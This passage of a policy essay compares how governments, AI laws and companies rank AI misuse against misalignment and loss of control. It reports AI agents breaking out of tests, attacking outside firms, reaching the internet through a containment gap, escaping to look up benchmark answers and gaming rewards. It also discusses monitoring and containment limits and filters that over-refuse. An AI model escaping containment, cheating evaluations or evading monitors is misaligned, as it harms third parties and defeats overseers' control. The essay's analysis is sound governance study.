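Britain provides some evidence that involving security agencies leads governments to focus on AI misuse. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute and gave it a criminal misuse team. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release announcing the change, lists partners including the Home Office, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. But a government already worried about AI crime would have involved the Home Office anyway, so the partnerships may have resulted from the focus on misuse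 rather than caused it. Working in security also doesn't always make people fear enemies most. The nuclear specialists in the national security survey feared a false warning more than sabotage.

The best-supported explanation is that governments use the legal powers they already have. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which limit who may receive a product, against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, attributed the restriction to the models' advanced hacking capabilities. Congress had passed no law for such a case, but the department already had the power to restrict exports. Export controls address the fear that a hostile state will get hold of a model. They do much less about a model that attacks a company while its developer is testing it,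 as happened several times that summer.

Criminal law has a similar slant because a crime requires an offender, so it can't outlaw misalignment in the way it outlaws misuse. In the month it renamed the institute, the British government also announced plans to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for producing images of child sexual abuse.

Product liability, medical device approval and vehicle recalls all predate today's AI, and each can deal with accidents in which a machine hurts people. Existing powers may therefore help explain why governments were slower to act on misalignment, but not why they would put misuse ahead of accidents.

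Some people also argue that misuse is easier to test for. To find out whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon, testers can give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then see which group gets further with a set of tasks. A test for misalignment has to show what a model would do in situations the testers may not have thought of, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

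It is plausible that governments focus on misuse because it is easier to test for than loss of control, but nobody seems to have shown that this has influenced them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed system of federal oversight, counts against this explanation because it finds that neither loss of control nor weapons capability has agreed evaluation methods. Testers can't let novices make a real pathogen, so they have to use harmless substitutes and guess how well the results would carry over. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models' alignment as well as their usefulness to attackers, so the difficulty of testing alignment has not stopped it from trying.

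### New names for two institutes

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote that renaming the institute the AI Security Institute brought it "into line with public expectations" (Kyle, 2025). This is a rare direct link between public opinion and a government's choice of AI risks, but it is weak. Kyle cited no poll, and his next sentence was about bias and freedom of speech, which the institute would not cover. He may have meant that the public expected a security body to stay out of arguments about speech, which has little to do with ranking misuse above system failure.

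Misuse dominated the announcement. Kyle's examples of serious risks were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which usually need someone with bad intentions. Dropping bias also removed one kind of system failure from the institute's work, since a model can discriminate without anyone intending it to. Kyle assigned work on bias to other programmes in the department.

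But the letter ended by warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors, and that the country could not afford to ignore them. Kyle also said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the rebranding added a criminal misuse team but otherwise mostly changed how ministers described the work.

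The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the AI industry, raised a different objection in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It interpreted the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security, and warned that such systems have cyber vulnerabilities of their own. This is partly a worry about flaws in the government's own tools, which an institute looking mainly for criminals could miss.

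The United States changed its institute more sharply in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are mainly misuse risks. The focus on demonstrable risks also put loss of control at a disadvantage, because the evidence for it then came mostly from laboratory experiments.

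Members of Congress have since proposed to strengthen CAISI and expand its role. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would establish the centre in statute and give it its own funding. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a bill that would have CAISI monitor how well AI systems can research and develop their own successors, which reflects concern about losing control of AI much more than concern about criminals. CAISI's funding may matter as much as its mandate. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that requiring models to pass an assessment before release would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models.

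### The executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration began to take AI risk seriously because of a model's skill at hacking. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, Mythos. Officials had spent months before that dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also says Mythos prompted the June executive order, which set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The think tank argues that this review is effectively a licensing system.

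Skill at hacking makes a model more useful to criminals, but it also makes a misaligned model more dangerous, so a government that tests for it gains some protection against both misuse and system failure. In June, however, the administration responded by restricting who could get the models, which protects mainly against misuse and does little if the model itself is misaligned.

Nobody outside the government can easily tell whether the review under the order also covers unintended behaviour. In August, five Democratic senators pressed the administration about its "opaque standards for evaluating a model's national security risk", as *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026) described them. A model might fail the review for resisting its developers, or it might fail only if it is useful to an attacker. The order's origin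 suggests that officials were mainly concerned about hacking, but this is a guess, because they have kept the process largely secret.

### What counts as a catastrophe

State laws are easier to classify because their definitions are public. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) set out the definition in its analysis of the bill. A frontier model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

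- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Getting a model's help with a weapon is misuse, at least when the person asking wants to hurt someone. A model that evades control is usually a system failure. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks and crimes could cover either, because a thief might tell an agent to steal and leave it unsupervised, or the agent might start stealing without being told to. The law treats misuse and system failure alike, which makes sense because it regulates developers, who have to prepare for both.

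The definition mostly leaves out ordinary mistakes. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a power-grid agent overloads a line by mistake. If the power cut killed 60 people, the death toll would be high enough for a catastrophe. But the accident would probably fall outside the definition however many people it killed, because the agent neither helped anyone build a weapon nor escaped human control, and a human engineer who made the same honest mistake would not be guilty of murder. If a model misread scans in hundreds of hospitals, the deaths would also not have occurred in a single incident, as the definition requires.

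The Quinnipiac question had much the same gap, but the gap matters less in law than in a poll because regulators of medicine, transport and energy already deal with many machine errors. SB 53 was never meant to replace those regulators. Still, anyone who reads only frontier AI laws will get the impression that system failure means an AI system going rogue.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower than its definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into a company's systems and injured nobody, its developer would not have to report the break-in as a loss of control, but might still have to report it if the model had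 deceived the developer along the way.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader than California's law. It counted a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request, as a safety incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly contains California's three clauses almost word for word, including the one on evading control.

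All three states have since enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a conservative think tank, considers transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that a developer can accurately describe a danger, whether from misuse or system failure, and still release the model.

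The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives loss of control the same status as misuse. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code links loss of control to causes including misalignment, deception and self-replication. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, which can include a model copying its own weights to an outside location.

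The pattern is fairly general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that all the American frontier bills cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes, and that most also cover loss of control. The EU's rules also cover broader risks to society. China has addressed unintended behaviour too. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote a Chinese standard that calls for providers to be cautious with models that can deceive humans, or replicate or modify themselves. The same standard also addresses misuse, which it defines to include political dissent, by requiring providers to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row.

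| Document or action | Harm or danger it covers | Does unintended AI behaviour count? |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's new remit, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Yes, as a risk for the future, but not bias |
| CAISI's remit, June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Not among the named priorities |
| RAISE Act as first passed, June 2025 | Weapons, serious crimes by unsupervised models | Yes, even before anyone is hurt |
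| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Yes |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Yes, but most mistakes don't |
| US executive order and export controls, June 2026 | Mainly hacking ability | Unclear |

The institutes and the executive branch come closest to the public's ranking of misuse above system failure. The laws, which took longer to write and had to define their terms, address misuse and misalignment more evenly.

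### The three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider and had passed none. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

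FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original July text closely followed California's definition of catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the definition again required at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and again included a model that evades control. The main change concerned misuse and added cyber weapons to the list of weapons a model must not help to build.

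MONITOR would go further and require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Such a licence could address misuse, system failure or both, depending on what the regulator tests for. A regulator that tested only for help with weapons could approve a badly misaligned model.

SAFE AI does the most to address system failure. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. For misuse, testing before release matters more, because most criminals can't access a model until it is released. A misaligned model can do damage as soon as its developer runs it, and the break-ins disclosed from July happened during companies' own tests.

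The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent attacked a hospital's network during a test, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer even though nobody had told the agent to attack. Developers would then have a financial reason to prevent such attacks, even if no regulator had thought to test for them. This liability might also cover the overloaded power line, which California's definition leaves out.

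How far this liability would reach depends on what "unintended" means and whether victims must prove that the developer was careless. If it means unintended by the developer, the rule would also cover some misuse, and a developer could be liable when a thief hijacks an agent with hidden instructions. If it means unintended by the user, the rule would not cover an ordinary fraudster's use of a chatbot, since the chatbot did what the fraudster wanted. Developers will presumably argue for the narrower reading, because they can fix a model but can't stop every thief.

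Another part of SAFE AI addresses AI systems that build better AI systems. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These provisions are meant for a future in which people lose control of AI without anyone acting maliciously, and have little to do with fraudsters or terrorists.

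The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. It has one Republican sponsor, while the other two bills have none.

### Before and after July 2026

Many official documents from before July 2026 mention loss of control, which suggests that the break-ins didn't put it on the political agenda. Wasil and Durgin quote the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which the United States, China and 27 other signatories named both "intentional misuse" and "unintended issues of control". A framework that four US senators published in 2024 was less balanced, stressing foreign adversaries, terrorists and other bad actors who might use AI to build weapons. Wasil and Durgin didn't collect statements systematically, so their examples can show that officials discussed loss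 of control in those years, but not how often.

A 2025 Senate bill, reproduced by Congress.wiki, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and also "scheming behavior", which means an AI system's attempts to deceive the people who design or operate it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have given the Energy Department 90 days to start testing for these dangers and for the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries. In June 2026 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Great American AI Act's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on state laws, ArcaMax reports.

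The FRONTIER Act comes close to a natural experiment on how news of an AI incident affects legislation. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped 10:56 the next morning, and its clause on evading control is nearly identical to one California had adopted ten months earlier. The sponsors almost certainly didn't write that clause because of the break-in. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as the core of the Great American AI Act, introduced after seven weeks of revision. It also notes that developers would have to report deception by a model, and a loss of control even if it did no harm, which is stricter than California's rule. The news might have influenced some last-minute wording, but hardly the bill's whole approach.

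The AI Kill Switch Act is much more likely to be an effect of the incidents. Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) connects it directly with the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down immediately. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* lists events that could lead the Homeland Security secretary to order a shutdown. They include attempts by an AI system to hide its capabilities or evade a shutdown order, loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. The $100 million figure is a tenth of California's financial threshold, and an AI system that hid its capabilities could trigger a shutdown without having harmed anyone.

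Similar proposals followed. In September, John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill in the Senate, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, though senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care. When the sponsors of SAFE AI published their outline in November, Jacobs complained that AI developers were regulating themselves even as their models escaped from tests and attacked outside firms, and Beyer also gave recent incidents as a reason for urgency (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,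 2026).

The incidents probably made lawmakers more willing to act on system failure and gave them a simple story about it. It is harder to say how much of the change they caused, because other things happened at nearly the same time. Mythos had already alarmed the administration in April. The bill on self-improving AI was a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, not to the break-ins. Members of Congress also faced an election in November, and large majorities of voters wanted more regulation.

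Misuse also stayed on the agenda after July. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026) publicised a bill for sharing information about AI threats. One supporter of the bill named both theft of a model by a foreign adversary and a serious loss of control as the worst threats. The executive branch's agenda is less clear. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and an auditor could look for either danger. A fairer test than this selection of prominent examples would count all AI bills, hearings and executive actions from the year before July and the months after it, and sort them by the harm they address.

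The public's ranking doesn't explain well what Congress did. Most Americans were more worried about misuse, but the bills that drew most on the summer's events were about AI that escapes control. If lawmakers were following public opinion, they were more likely responding to the broad support for independent safety standards.

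## How the ranking appears in company safeguards and research funding

AI companies guard against both misuse and misalignment. Safeguards against misuse matter most once outsiders can use a model, while safeguards against misalignment matter from the first training run. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's written thresholds were firmer for misuse than for loss of control. By the autumn, the company was halting training because of what its models had done. It isn't possible to say which risk gets more research money, because funders rarely report spending by risk and many projects address both.

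### Which safeguard addresses which risk

| Safeguard | What it does | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Block or redirect dangerous requests | Misuse |
| Vetted access | Limits the riskiest abilities to approved customers | Misuse |
| Account bans | Cut off users who try to do harm | Misuse |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Leaves the model with less knowledge that an attacker could use | Misuse |
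| Alignment training | Teaches the model to pursue what its developers and users want | Misalignment |
| Interpretability | Looks inside the model for signs of unwanted goals | Misalignment |
| Containment | Keeps the model inside a closed computing environment | System failure |
| Halting a run | Stops training or testing when a model misbehaves | System failure |
| Securing the weights | Prevents anyone, including the model, from copying it to an outside computer | Both |

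The first four safeguards are for a bad user with an obedient model, and the next four are for a model that may misbehave whoever is using it. Google DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, is divided similarly. Its misuse measures are meant to keep attackers away from dangerous capabilities. Its misalignment measures are meant to train the model well, then monitor and restrict it in case the training failed.

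Some safeguards help against both misuse and system failure. A model that has learned less about hacking is less useful to a criminal and less able to break into a company's systems on its own. Training a model to refuse criminals' requests is meant to prevent misuse, but it uses the same methods as other alignment training.

Securing a model's weights protects against both misuse and system failure. A thief can strip out the safeguards, and a model can escape by copying its own weights to an outside server. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights. These make copying harder for both a spy and a misaligned model.

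Hardly anything in the table would stop an ordinary accident, such as a misread scan.

### What the companies' frameworks require

The largest developers publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, partly to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation and loss of control. The first three are mainly about misuse, although the weapons category also includes accidents.

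OpenAI divides each risk except manipulation into three tiers. For weapons, the tiers mostly describe what a model could help someone do. A model reaches the second tier if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. For loss of control, the tiers describe what a model could do by itself. A model at the second tier works about as well as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection in several kinds of test. At the third, people monitoring the model can no longer rule out that it is evading their control.

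In the framework, the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" and may change substantially, except those for AI that improves itself. The approach to manipulation is also exploratory, so misuse doesn't always get the firmer rules. But the two risks with settled tiers, cyberattacks and weapons, are mainly risks of misuse.

One likely reason is that companies, like governments, have difficulty testing for misalignment. A model that shows no skill at deception may have deceived the testers, so tests for the second loss-of-control tier become less reliable as a model approaches that tier.

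If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework applies to released models, but to internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that they get around oversight.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that its Astra model was the first to reach that threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover both abuse by users and alignment.

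OpenAI paused some training that summer but also started rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Rules written for hypothetical models may well need updating when the models exist, but a threshold doesn't restrain a company much if the company can rewrite it when a product gets close to crossing it. It is also unclear who was applying the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for them, which OpenAI disputes.

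The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds for much the same kinds of misuse. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for help with weapons but none for hacking, which its Mythos model became known for a year later. Both policies also had thresholds for AI that does AI research. These thresholds only partly concern system failure, because such an AI could speed up progress beyond anyone's control even if it did exactly what its developers asked.

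| Framework | Misuse thresholds | Thresholds for the model's own role | What they require |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Cyberattacks, weapons; manipulation still exploratory | Loss of control, mostly exploratory | No deployment until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation | AI that speeds up or automates AI research; an exploratory approach to misalignment | Stronger security and a safety review before release, and before large-scale internal use of advanced AI researchers |
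| Anthropic, May 2025 | Weapons | AI that automates AI research | Stronger security; filters for weapons; a written case on misaligned goals for AI research |

The Google DeepMind and Anthropic versions compared here predate the break-ins of 2026, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy to rely more on regular risk reports. But all three companies already had some rule about the model's own role before those incidents, and lawmakers had already written about loss of control.

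### One model under two names

Anthropic's handling of Fable and Mythos shows how a company acts when misuse is its main worry. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a handful of organisations access to Mythos because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version less than three months later.

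Van Weelie (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for the public and passes higher-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only vetted partners can use it. Anthropic said the safeguards were needed because people could otherwise misuse Fable's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*).

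This arrangement would make much less sense as protection against misalignment. If the model has an unwanted goal, both Fable and Mythos have it, and the approved customers get the version with fewer restraints. Anthropic can check that a security firm has no criminal intentions, but it can't use that check to predict what the model will do on the firm's network.

Because attackers are rare, filters can also block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from someone who wants to build a weapon, and a filter wrongly stops 1% of the others. It would turn away about 1,000 students and researchers for each attacker it might catch. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that "substantially reduces false positives".

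Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's September versions of the two models also addressed complaints that they refused too much. Customers can't easily tell whether a drop in refusals comes from a better filter, which blocks fewer innocent users but just as many attackers, or from a looser one, which blocks fewer of both.

OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra. It planned a broad release but initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

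### Moonshot removes hacking data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI can't rely on vetting or banning users of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it publishes the model's weights and can't take them back. Filters also offer little protection, since users can remove them. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of the previous version, K3, didn't block help with offensive hacking at all.

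According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the practice environments where the model learns by trial and error, but kept its general coding skills.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. The effect was modest.

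| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, only about a sixth of the 57.2 points K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3. Much of the model's hacking skill probably comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

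The cuts achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's model on this test, but would have beaten it without the cuts. But this is a weak standard if every company applies it, because each can release a model as dangerous as any already available, and a single careless company raises the limit for everyone. A determined group could also download K3.1 Pro and train it on hacking material again, though that takes skill and money that many criminals don't have.

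The cuts do less to prevent system failure. Constantin notes that K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Less knowledge of hacking might make such an escape harder, but it wouldn't make the model less likely to try to cheat.

The rest of the training may even have increased that inclination. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company used substantially more computing power than before on this stage, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that models can game those rewards, for example by bypassing safeguards when cheating earns a higher score. It is unknown whether this happened with K3.1 Pro.

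### OpenAI stops its training runs

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model being trained on a search task found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model was supposed to use an offline copy of the web.

No outside user was involved, so filters, vetting and bans would not have helped. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

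Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports an 11-day pause ending on 1 October, apparently counted from the incident. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) places the decision to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, so the full pause may have lasted less than a week.

In explaining the pause, OpenAI said it had a safety case for the run, a structured argument, with evidence, that the run was safe. The argument assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Three days before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement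 learning run. The September run shows that such documentation is unreliable when its assumptions are wrong.

OpenAI has since taken its frontier training off the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also describes a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Stopping other kinds of misbehaviour may still require a person's decision. Fortune reported that under the procedures OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools would raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff would then have 30 minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm. If those limits still apply, an agent that misbehaved without reaching the internet could keep going for an hour after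 the problem is detected before anyone orders a halt.

A pause gives engineers time to repair the containment, but it doesn't make the model better aligned. Containment works however well or badly the model is aligned, as long as the model can't find another gap. Pausing to repair it is a reasonable response to one incident, but less reassuring as a long-term plan, because more capable models will be better at finding gaps.

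### Models that never leave the company

A company that keeps a model to itself prevents most misuse. Fraudsters and terrorists can't use it unless they steal the weights, take over an employee's account or work there. But the risk from misalignment remains, because the model still writes code and uses tools inside the company. OpenAI acknowledged in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable.

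AI companies also use unreleased models for important work. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic tasks, and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company called it one of many exploratory versions and had no plans to release it. If such a model were misaligned, it could in principle pass flaws to its successors through the data it generated, or leave weaknesses in the code meant to contain those successors.

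Keeping a model inside the company reduces system failure somewhat. Fewer people depend on it, so its mistakes hurt fewer of them, and the company can watch everything it does. But the 2026 incidents show that this isn't enough. Mills points out that unreleased models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, so the public was exposed to them anyway.

The question has divided employees. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the companies should reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted them to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what share of staff agree with them.

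The choice between these proposals depends largely on which risk worries you. Restricting models to internal use solves most of the problem if you mainly fear misuse, but if you mainly fear misalignment, it makes more sense to halt training until researchers can control the models. Anthropic's reply to Mills reflected the concern about misalignment, though it didn't endorse a halt. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training. The company said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which doesn't address what a model might do before release.

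OpenAI's November document does address it, by assigning safeguards to each stage. During research the company contains its models, during internal use it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after release it guards against both misuse and misalignment. The May framework had covered internal use only in part.

### Who pays for what

The clearest recent spending figure is for computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If that is on top of the computing power used for the original work, monitoring uses a sixth of the total.

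That money goes mostly towards preventing system failure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* explains that the system checks a model's internal activity each time the model processes a token (a word or part of a word). It sends possible problems to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. The system could also catch an employee who told a model to steal data, but its main purpose is to watch the models. The 20% is an operating cost, not research funding, and OpenAI has given no matching figure for its filters and fraud investigations. The 20% therefore can't show that OpenAI spends more on misalignment than on misuse.

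Philanthropic funding is hard to divide between misuse and system failure, even within one programme. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Most of the topics it listed concerned misalignment, but two had more to do with misuse: jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

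Some government money has a clearer purpose, such as the £15 million with which Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping AI systems aligned and under control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the project's backers, so anyone adding up government and company spending could easily count the same money twice. The institute also pays for tests of misuse and system failure from its own budget, and a test of a model's hacking skill is relevant to both risks.

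These figures come from different years and measure different things, so they can't be added up, and there doesn't seem to be a reliable total for either risk. A researcher could estimate the totals by classifying each project by the harm it is meant to prevent, with a separate group for projects that address both risks. But the ranking might still depend on how the money in that group was divided. If $30 million of a $100 million total went to misuse, $40 million to system failure and $30 million to projects addressing both, system failure's share could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, so either risk could come first.

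Counting only projects with "AI safety" in their description would also skew the comparison, because it would miss much of the spending on misuse. Banks spend money on stopping fraud, and police forces on catching fraudsters, but hardly anyone counts this as AI safety funding, even when the fraudsters use AI. There is therefore no good evidence that research money follows the public's ranking or goes against it.

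### Do companies gain from either story?

Some people suspect that AI companies emphasise misuse to protect themselves. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to steal from a pensioner, the developer can ban the fraudster and side with the victim. But the product is at fault if the model attacks a business by itself, and the developer may have to pay for the damage.

The companies' behaviour in 2026 only partly fits this. Anthropic eventually classed its break-ins as misalignment, a worse admission about a product than an operational failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. A company trying to put all the blame on users would be unlikely to volunteer that. Misuse isn't a convenient excuse either, since concern about hacking led the US government to restrict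 Anthropic's models in June.

Anthropic's position in August was more self-serving. According to the same Axios report, the company argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had begun disclosing its own models' break-ins only weeks earlier.

Some people suspect the opposite, that companies talk about rogue AI because a machine that might escape human control sounds powerful, and investors like powerful products. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in which both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation could keep up, released their most powerful models so far, and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

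That timing looks bad, but companies that were both frightened of AI and afraid of losing to competitors would have acted at much the same time. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

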